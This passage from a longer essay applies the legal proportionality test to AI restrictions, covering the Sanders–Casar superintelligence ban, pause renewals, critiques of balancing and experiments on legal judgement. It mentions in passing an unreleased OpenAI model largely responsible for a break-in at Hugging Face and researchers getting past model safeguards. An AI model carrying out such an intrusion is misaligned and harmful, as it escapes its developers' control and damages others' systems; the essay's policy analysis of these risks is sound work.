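In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much larger pause. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person would face up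 to 20 years in prison.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. The bill is still a useful test case because its pause covers development as well as release and has no fixed end.

The bill's aim of keeping AI under human control is legitimate, but its definition of superintelligence is more troublesome. The sponsors' summary defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. "Match" is a low bar in 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Reason is a libertarian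 magazine that dislikes most regulation, but its objection is a good one. If it is right, the permanent ban would outlaw products that many millions of people use, and its supporters would have to justify that loss rather than the loss of a future system.

Unlike a pause on deployment, a pause on development can prevent harm from models that have not been deployed. A deployment pause would not have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never deployed the model mainly responsible. This is a strong argument that release rules are not an equally effective alternative to a development pause when the concern is loss of control. Supervised testing on isolated computers might be an equally effective alternative, and it would allow research to continue.

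The bill at least states the pause's purpose, which is to give officials time to build an agency and write rules. But the pause would last until they finished. An administration that disliked AI could prolong it by not staffing the agency, as could a Congress that never funded it. Developers abroad would continue in the meantime, unless the international agreements the bill calls for came quickly. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting an existing body such as CAISI review models under interim rules if the new agency missed a deadline.

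The loss would be serious because the pause would stop everything advanced models do, including work on medicine and software defence. If the harm is also serious on the three-grade scale, even a tie between harm and loss requires reliable evidence. On a finer scale, human extinction would count for far more than lost research, and weaker evidence could be enough. The dispute over the bill is therefore largely about how probable the worst outcomes are, which the four steps can't determine.

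### When a pause becomes a ban

A publication ban prohibits anyone from releasing weights above some level of danger, while a pause only delays the release of a given model. This distinction applies to hosted models, which a provider can switch back on within a day, and to weights that a developer still holds. Weights already online cannot be paused.

A pause is temporary, so its suitability depends on what people do during it. In June, Anthropic used a pause to build a classifier. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 achieved less, since researchers easily got past the model's safeguards. If nobody tests the model, repairs it or protects the systems at risk during a pause, the pause only postpones the danger.

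Each renewal of a pause delays adversaries less than the one before. Suppose again that sophisticated adversaries need five months on average to find a substitute. At that rate of 0.2 a month, the chance that they still have no substitute after n months is e^(−0.2n). Another month's pause delays them only if they still lack one, so the sixth month has e^(−1), or 37 per cent, of the first month's effect, and the twelfth has e^(−2.2), or 11 per cent. Lawful users lose about as much in the twelfth month as in the first, so a regulator who renews a 30-day pause eleven times has imposed a ban of about a year and justified only the first part of it.

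Each renewal of a pause should require new evidence and meet a higher standard than the last. The Center for American Progress would give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Disclosure is the most useful of these safeguards for a short pause because the pause may end before a court or Congress can act.

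The evidence differs from one measure to another, and so do the people who hold it.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | How many legitimate security requests the gate blocks, whom it refuses and why, and how often approved accounts are misused | Providers, and whoever approves the users |
| Emergency order against a released model | What a flaw lets people do that other models don't, and how the provider responded to the warning | Government testers, the provider and whoever found the flaw |
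| EU recall | An evaluation showing a systemic risk, and reasons why a repair would not be enough | The Commission's AI Office |
| Open-ended development pause | Which dangers arise before release, what work remains before the pause can end, and how far foreign developers have got | The agency that would end the pause, with outside experts |

For emergency orders, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first score measures marginal risk. Companies that sell models have an interest in low scores, so government testers should do their own scoring.

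They could do the most important part quickly. A tester who receives a report like Amazon's can give the same tasks to half a dozen other models and see which succeed. Anthropic cited such a comparison on the evening the June order arrived. If the Commerce Department made one before sending the letter, it has not published the result.

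## Whether the test is too indeterminate to guide decisions

Many of the closer results so far depended on a judgement that another careful person could make differently, such as rating the evidence for a publication ban "plausible" rather than "not evidently false". Critics of proportionality think courts face this problem wherever they use the test, not only with AI. Their objections are easy to run together, but they need different answers:

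- Openness and safety have no common measure, so nobody can weigh one against the other.
- Reviewers fill in the scales by intuition and then present the result as a calculation.
- The result depends on how the reviewer describes the aim and the alternatives.
- A right that officials may weigh against anything no longer protects much.

### Weighing things that have no common measure

Philosophers call the lack of a common measure for different interests incommensurability. For open weights, no unit could express both a researcher's lost access and a hospital's avoided cyberattack. In 1988 the American justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing unlike interests to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013), a survey of the debate by the German law professor Niels Petersen, takes its title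 from that remark.

The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina makes this a central argument of his 2017 book against proportionality. In his view, a gain in safety doesn't make up for a loss of freedom the way a gain in money makes up for a loss of money, just as making a house bigger doesn't make it prettier. He accepts that people can choose reasonably between a big house and a pretty one, but denies that they do it by working out which has more of some single quantity.

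The usual reply is that constitutional values are more like apples and oranges than like lines and rocks. In *On Apples and Oranges*, Borowski takes this comparison from the American law professor Alexander Aleinikoff, who pointed out that a shopper can weigh both fruits or compare their prices. Aleinikoff added that it is difficult to find a scale that doesn't simply reflect the judges' own preferences. Alexy answers that judges should compare values by their importance "from the point of view of the constitution". This specifies what judges should compare, but few constitutions say much about how important it is to be able to download model weights.

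The reply works when one side clearly outweighs the other. If a two-week wait for test results would prevent an epidemic, anyone can see that the wait is worthwhile without a common unit. Borowski adds that a judge only has to decide which side is weightier, not by how much.

Alexy's formula needs more than a ranking, however, because it multiplies and divides. Petersen objects that the choice of numbers can then decide the case. The narrow publication ban shows that he is right. It came out as a tie because Alexy counts a moderate loss as 2 and a serious harm as 4. If they counted as 10 and 15, the same ratings would give 1.33 and openness would prevail. With 2 and 5, they would give 0.8 and the ban would prevail. Borowski replies that three grades are nearly as easy to justify as a simple ranking. That may be true, but it doesn't justify the distances between the grades, which matter whenever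 one side has the greater harm and the other has the better evidence. The testing duty passes with all three sets of numbers. So a clear result from the formula deserves some trust, but a tie means only that the case is too close for the formula to decide.

Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, suggests comparing how fully each value is satisfied, which doesn't require a common unit. Suppose a ban leaves people with 90 per cent of the possible openness and raises their protection from 20 to 60 per cent of the possible maximum. Those percentages are comparable even if openness and protection are not. Chapman acknowledges that such figures don't show how much each value matters to the public. The German scholar Benjamin Rusteberg, whom Petersen cites, doubts that anyone can say what the full achievement of a public aim would be. That is a serious problem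 here because, although full openness is easy to picture (every developer would publish everything), nobody can say what complete safety from misuse would look like.

### Cases where neither side is better

Even if many comparisons are possible, some may have no answer. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott illustrates this with a British rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. The government wanted to deter forced marriages, but the rule also kept willing couples apart. If it had prevented almost no forced marriages, it would clearly have been disproportionate. If it had prevented a great many and delayed only a few couples, it would clearly have been justified. Somewhere in between, Endicott thinks, it is neither true nor false that the benefit outweighs the harm, just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Judges must still decide such cases,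 and he thinks the law can have good reasons to give them that power. (In 2011 the UK Supreme Court decided for the couples.)

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a more hopeful account, which some legal theorists have applied to proportionality. She argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. It holds between options that are valuable in different ways but belong to the same general range of value. For example, a reviewer might be unable to rank a six-month publication ban against immediate release. If the two were equally good, shortening the ban by one day would make it the better option. Most people would find that the day changes nothing, so the two aren't equal. They can still be compared, though. For a dangerous model, a one-day ban is clearly better than immediate release and a fifty-year ban is clearly worse, and it is hard to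 believe that adding a single day at some point between them makes comparison impossible.

If Chang is right, a reviewer in such a case may reasonably choose either option, but should commit to the choice and take responsibility for it rather than toss a coin. This is a good reply to the charge that decisions in close cases are irrational, but it is much less useful to an official who has to make one, because it doesn't settle which option to choose or who should choose it. Alexy would leave ties to the legislature, while some supporters of Chang's view would let courts settle those that involve basic justice.

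Her account also suggests that severity grades miss differences in the kind of burden a rule imposes. Registering their name before downloading a model takes people a minute, so Alexy would presumably call a rule requiring it a light interference. Someone who has lived under a police state might consider it an insult or a threat. They would disagree about what kind of burden the rule imposes, even though they agree on how long registration takes, and a three-grade scale can't represent that disagreement.

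### Filling in the scales

Webber argues in *Proportionality, Balancing, and the Cult of Constitutional Rights Scholarship* that talk of costs and weights hides more of the reasoning about rights than it shows. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had earlier complained that judges have no rational standards for weighing.

Urbina turns this complaint into a dilemma, which Mathews (2017) describes in a *Book Review*. If proportionality requires judges to get as much as possible of all the values at stake, they need a common measure, which Urbina thinks doesn't exist. On the other understanding, proportionality invites judges to engage in "open-ended moral reasoning, unconstrained by legal sources". They can then use any good argument, but a developer who wants to know in advance whether a ban is lawful will learn very little from the test.

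Alexy replies that he has only ever claimed that balancing gives one right answer in some cases, and that these cases are interesting enough to make the method worthwhile. Borowski thinks critics who demand a fully objective standard are asking for a certainty that no other kind of legal interpretation offers.

Two of the running cases support Alexy. If a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models aims to stop criminals, it fails at necessity on almost any view of how much openness matters. A short testing duty passes on almost any view too. Neither result is trivial, since officials in Washington were considering measures against Chinese models in the summer of 2026. So Habermas's complaint goes too far, but Urbina's point about prediction still holds in close cases, which people are most likely to take to court.

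Alexy also argues that the structure is useful even when the answer is uncertain, because it shows which premises a judge has to defend. If a regulator writes "the evidence is plausible", an opponent knows what to challenge, which is an advantage over a decision that simply mentions national security. That advantage is lost if the regulator decides first and chooses the ratings afterwards, and an outsider can seldom tell. Tsakyrakis, in *Total Freedom*, suspects that judges rely on proportionality partly because it eases their anxiety about whether they have the authority to decide such questions. He concludes that we would be better off without proportionality. One could instead require reviewers to record their ratings before they work out the result, which would be an easy improvement whether or not he is right about judges' motives.

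### Describing the aim and the alternatives

In 1985 Austrian authorities seized a satirical film about God before a cinema in Innsbruck could show it. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the seizure in 1994, accepting that the state was protecting people's right to respect for their religious feelings. Tsakyrakis criticised the decision in an earlier article. The state's interest was weighty when described as protecting a right, but slight when described as sparing Catholics from a film that none of them had to watch.

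Officials could state the aim of restricting weights so broadly that every alternative to a ban looks inadequate. The result also depends on which alternatives a reviewer considers. A reviewer who thinks the United States and China could realistically reach an agreement may find a national ban unnecessary, while one who considers only what a government can do alone probably will not.

Narrow, measurable aims reduce this freedom, which is why courts ask for them, but somebody still has to choose the aim. A better reply comes from what Germany's constitutional court does in practice. When it strikes down a statute at the balancing step, it usually avoids comparing unlike values. Three of its cases show how:

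- The state of Hesse required publishers to give its libraries a free copy of every publication. The court accepted the aim, but held that the state had to compensate a publisher of expensive art books with small print runs.
- A statute made courts announce publicly that a person could no longer manage their own affairs, but only if the reason was alcoholism or squandering money, which accounted for about a tenth of such cases. The stated aim of protecting people who did business with them applied equally to the rest, so the court suspected that the real purpose was to shame them.
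- In 2007 the court rejected a rule that people who care for horses' hooves must train as full farriers. They could learn the theory of the other techniques and refer a horse to a farrier when necessary.

Reviewers could decide many disputes about weights on similar grounds, without having to say how much openness is worth. For example, they could require the state to pay for small developers' tests, reject a ban that covers Chinese models but not equally dangerous American ones, or insist on an exception for people responding to an attack.

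Courts elsewhere also avoid relying on a single comparison. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) summarises a large research project on court rulings from Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa. In most of these countries, a law that failed usually failed both necessity and balancing, which makes the results less dependent on any one judgement. But a carefully drafted ban, with a narrow aim and sensible exceptions, would pass all the other checks, and the reviewer would then have to weigh openness against safety.

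### Rights that can always be outweighed

Tsakyrakis's deeper objection is moral. According to the legal philosopher Kyritsis, Tsakyrakis thinks proportionality rests on an implausible idea of "total freedom", the freedom to do whatever one wants. If every wish counts as a right until the state justifies limiting it, then important rights have no higher status than whims. German law is an obvious target for this objection because its general freedom of action covers even riding a horse in the woods.

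The philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a well-known alternative. He thought of rights as trumps, which governments may not override merely to make people somewhat better off overall. But he allowed that a government may override even free speech to prevent a catastrophe. Supporters of publication bans say they are trying to prevent one, so thinking of rights as trumps does not settle the main dispute.

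The law professor Frederick Schauer compares rights to armour. A large enough bullet can pierce armour, but this doesn't show that it is useless or that it is the same sort of thing as a bullet. Petersen is less convinced by the comparison, because Schauer doesn't explain how to tell how thick the armour is without considering consequences.

Some evidence suggests that the language of balancing weakens rights. In one of the Israel Democracy Institute's experiments, 322 practising lawyers and law students considered a proposal to limit criminal suspects' rights to protect public safety. Those applying the necessity test rejected the proposal more often than those applying the balancing test. This partly supports Tsakyrakis, but it is a better argument for taking the necessity test seriously than for abandoning the proportionality test altogether.

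*Whatever Works*, a review article on proportionality as a constitutional doctrine, defends the test on purely practical grounds. On this view, the test is justified if it leads governments to respect rights more than they otherwise would, so it needs no theory of total freedom. This seems the most convincing reply to Tsakyrakis, though it makes the test's value depend on how people behave when they use it.

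### What happens when experts apply the test

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports an experiment from the summer of 2013 in which 331 Israeli lawyers and legal academics judged a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each participant read one randomly assigned version of the plan. The 16 versions combined four descriptions of the goal with four descriptions of the threat to people's rights. Participants answered a yes-or-no question for each step of the proportionality test and then rated the plan as a whole.

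The table shows how each change in the description affected the estimated chance that a participant would call the plan proportionate. Within each group, each row adds to the one before it.

| Change in the description | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **Goal** | |
| The plan would prevent an attack, not punish a past one | +20.0 |
| The attack would be severe | −1.2 (not significant) |
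| The targets are senior figures | +7.6 (not significant) |
| **Threat to rights** | |
| The army can't arrest the suspects instead | +13.6 (borderline) |
| Their car is outside the city, with fewer bystanders | +23.7 |
| They are on a motorcycle, so it carries no other passengers | +1.9 (not significant) |

Overall, the facts moved the judgements in the direction the law requires. The severity of the attack made no detectable difference, although severity is central to balancing. The description of severity may have been too weak, or the sample too small.

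Approval varied more with political views than with any single fact. The estimated chance of approval was 90.9 per cent for hawks, 78.1 per cent for centrists and 52.1 per cent for doves. This is only a correlation, since researchers can't assign political views at random. Hawks and doves responded to the facts in much the same way, so they seem to have started from different positions and moved in the same direction. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and his co-authors infer that incommensurability is a smaller problem in practice than critics expect, but that the experts' own preferences are a large problem.

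Using all four steps didn't reduce the influence of those political preferences, which if anything mattered slightly more, and it didn't make people more sensitive to the facts. It did lower approval. The chance of approval was 75.9 per cent when only the balancing question counted and 45.2 per cent when a plan had to pass every step. (The article reports a drop of 24 points, which doesn't match its own percentages.) Some drop was to be expected, because a plan that passes all four steps must also pass balancing. The comparison is imperfect because every participant answered all the questions, so nobody used balancing alone.

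This applies only partly to AI. Opinions on open weights don't yet follow party lines as closely as Israeli opinions on security do. The same American administration encouraged open models in 2025 and considered discouraging the use of Chinese ones a year later. On the other hand, participants in the experiment could take the facts as given. Someone reviewing a publication ban has to decide whether the model helps attackers, and their preferences can influence that judgment too.

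The Israel Democracy Institute also describes a study in which 289 academic specialists in the ethics and law of war and 234 American and Israeli officers said how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on an enemy headquarters. The academics' median answer was 125, but the middle half of their answers spanned 450 deaths, or 3.6 times the median. The officers' median was 50, and the middle half of their answers spanned 183. Both groups accepted more deaths when the target was more valuable, but respondents disagreed on how many.

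Reviewers of AI restrictions would probably show the same pattern. They might all agree that a more dangerous model justifies a longer delay but disagree about whether the delay should be four months or four years. This is a good reason for legislators to specify the length of the delay in the law.

Judges may be better than other experts at ignoring how a case is worded. Van Aaken and Sarel (2025), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, gave administrative judges, law students and other students differently worded versions of legal cases. The wording had very little effect on the judges when they applied the proportionality test, although other psychological effects still influenced them in unrelated decisions. So a government lawyer probably can't sway a judge by saying that a ban "stops one attack in ten" instead of "lets nine in ten through". However, choosing the right aim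 for a ban is harder than resisting a change of wording. A ban meant to delay novices raises different legal questions from one meant to stop a foreign army, and ignoring the phrasing doesn't help a judge decide which aim is the right one.

The most important result for AI comes from *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, in which Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 253 American judges problems of statutory interpretation designed to provoke political bias. Members of the public divided according to their cultural values, and law students divided almost as much, but the judges and a group of 217 lawyers did not. However, the judges were as polarised as the public about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. Legal training seems to keep political bias out of how people interpret the law, but not out of their beliefs about what is dangerous.

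A publication ban depends mostly on beliefs of the second kind, such as how strong the evidence of biological risk is. A judge may interpret the statute impartially and still let a general outlook on technology affect that assessment. The encouraging result about interpreting statutes may not carry over either, because a statute about littering (one of the problems in the study) leaves much less room for values than balancing does. Most of the people who would apply the four steps to AI, such as officials, legislators and laboratory staff, also aren't judges.

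Temporary restrictions may also be too easy to renew. The Israel Democracy Institute reports experiments in which people were more willing to allow physical force in the interrogation of terrorism suspects if the policy was already in place and about to expire, however long it had been in force. The case for a publication ban weakens each month, as similar weights become more likely to be available elsewhere, yet this effect could make the ban easier to renew.

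### Would another method do better?

Petersen and Borowski agree that criticism of balancing has little practical force unless the critics can offer a better method. For AI, the main alternatives are fixed rules, capability thresholds and cost-benefit analysis.

A fixed rule settles the balance once, in general terms, so that nobody has to weigh the interests again in each case. In American libel law, for example, public officials who sue over a false statement about their official conduct have had to prove since 1964 that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. This makes the law more predictable for newspapers. Borowski objects that a fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong answer in a hard case, and that judges who take the rule seriously can't correct it. A rule that always exempted published weights, for example, would still apply to a model that could guide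 novices through making a virus.

Fixed categories don't keep politics out of court decisions either. Petersen cites scholars who make this point with *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. The judges presented their decision as an application of freedom of contract, and ever since, critics have accused them of imposing their own economic views.

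A capability threshold is a fixed numerical rule. It is useful when experts agree on the direction but not the amount, because legislators choose the amount once and testers then apply it to every model. But the threshold should measure danger, and China's reported limit of two trillion parameters and the European limit on training computation both measure size. A limit on measured hacking ability is closer to the aim, but it needs frequent adjustment, and each adjustment raises the question of value again.

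Cost-benefit analysis deals with incommensurability by putting a price on everything. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that price, a publication ban that removed a one in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack killing a million people would be worth about $1.3 billion a year. If the chance were one in 10 million, it would be worth about $1.3 million a year. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the method's precision is mostly illusory here. Commey's ranking of release policies had a similar weakness, because it changed with the assumed ranges. Still, an explicit price lets opponents see what the analyst assumed and substitute their own figure.

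Boot (2017) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who saw no scale for comparing how much very different goods contribute to the common good. This problem affects anyone choosing between public policies, not just judges, and no method removes it.

| Method | Unlike values | Intuition | Description of the aim | Force of rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Legislators or judges compare them once | Little room, except at the edges of the rule | Matters mainly when someone writes the rule | Strong if the rule favours the right |
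| Capability threshold | Legislators compare them when they choose the level | Little room once the test is fixed | Decides which ability to test | Full protection below the line, little above it |
| Cost-benefit analysis | The analyst prices both | Hidden in the prices and probabilities | Decides which effects to count | None beyond the price |
| Proportionality test | The reviewer compares them in each case | Much room in close cases | Matters at every step | Some, mainly through necessity |

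Courts could also keep the proportionality test but stop after necessity. The German law professor Bernhard Schlink has long argued that they should do much less balancing. Stopping at necessity would remove that step, which is the most open to intuition, and the experiment with the 322 lawyers and students suggests that necessity protects rights well. But on the strict reading of necessity, even a very burdensome ban could survive. To strike it down, a court would need the looser Canadian reading, and deciding whether an alternative is close enough to a ban in effectiveness is itself a kind of balancing.

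Petersen is right that the alternatives aren't clearly better, but this doesn't show that judges should do the balancing. The alternatives mostly move the choice between values earlier, to when legislators or regulators set the rule, threshold or price. For model weights, this is often better, because developers need to know the limit before spending heavily on training. The four steps are then more useful for choosing and defending that limit than for deciding each release from scratch.

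### Two reviewers of one publication ban

Suppose a government forbids a company from publishing the weights of a new model that is clearly better at hacking than any open model. The ban will end when equally capable weights are public. Two careful reviewers, Ines and Tom, read the same case file and apply the strict German version of the test.

They agree that delaying unskilled attackers is a legitimate aim. They also agree that the ban is suitable, because it will keep the model from at least some of those attackers until a rival publishes something similar. At necessity, Ines would prefer to publish the model with hardened safeguards. But she accepts that attackers have been able to undo the safeguards of every model in the published tests, so she can't show that this would work equally well. (If they followed the Canadian version, they might part here, over how close an alternative has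 to come. That would be a disagreement about the law, not about AI.)

They disagree at the balancing stage. Ines thinks a foreign laboratory will publish a comparable model within weeks, so she expects the ban to prevent about two serious attacks. Tom expects that to take most of a year, so he thinks the ban will prevent eight. They also disagree about how many attacks the ban would have to prevent to justify what researchers and companies lose.

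| | Attacks the ban would prevent | Attacks needed to justify it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 5 | Against the ban |
| Tom | 8 | 3 | For the ban |

Ines and Tom can check whether they disagree about facts or values by each assuming the other's estimate. If Ines believed Tom's figure of eight, she would support the ban, because eight is more than five. If Tom believed her figure of two, he would oppose it. Their values differ, but they disagree about the ban because their estimates differ, so better evidence about when the next strong open model will appear could resolve the disagreement.

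Now suppose Ines cares more about openness and would accept the ban only if it prevented ten attacks. Tom's estimate would no longer persuade her. If both believed that the ban would prevent eight attacks, they would still disagree because their values differ. Both would reject the ban below three attacks and accept it at ten or more. Evidence can settle the case only if it moves both their estimates out of the range between those thresholds.

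Real reviewers rarely have such exact figures, and the study of American judges suggests that reviewers' estimates may follow their existing views. Ines might believe in a quick foreign release partly because she dislikes bans. As a precaution, each reviewer could write down the number of attacks that would justify the ban before seeing any estimate of how many it would prevent. They could also agree in advance on which test results or foreign releases would change their estimates. In this case the reviewers will know within a year who was right about the delay, but if the company has published the weights by then, Tom can't get them back.

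A ban aimed at biological weapons would divide them differently. At first they would probably disagree about the facts, since the laboratory evidence is limited and the models have improved since researchers collected it. Suppose they then agreed that the ban would remove a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of an epidemic that kills a million people. Ines might treat this like any other measure that saves 100 lives a year on average. Tom might give it much more weight, because a society may never recover from losing a million people at once. A larger trial with novices could change their estimate of the probability, but they would still have to decide whether to give extra weight to losing so many people at once.
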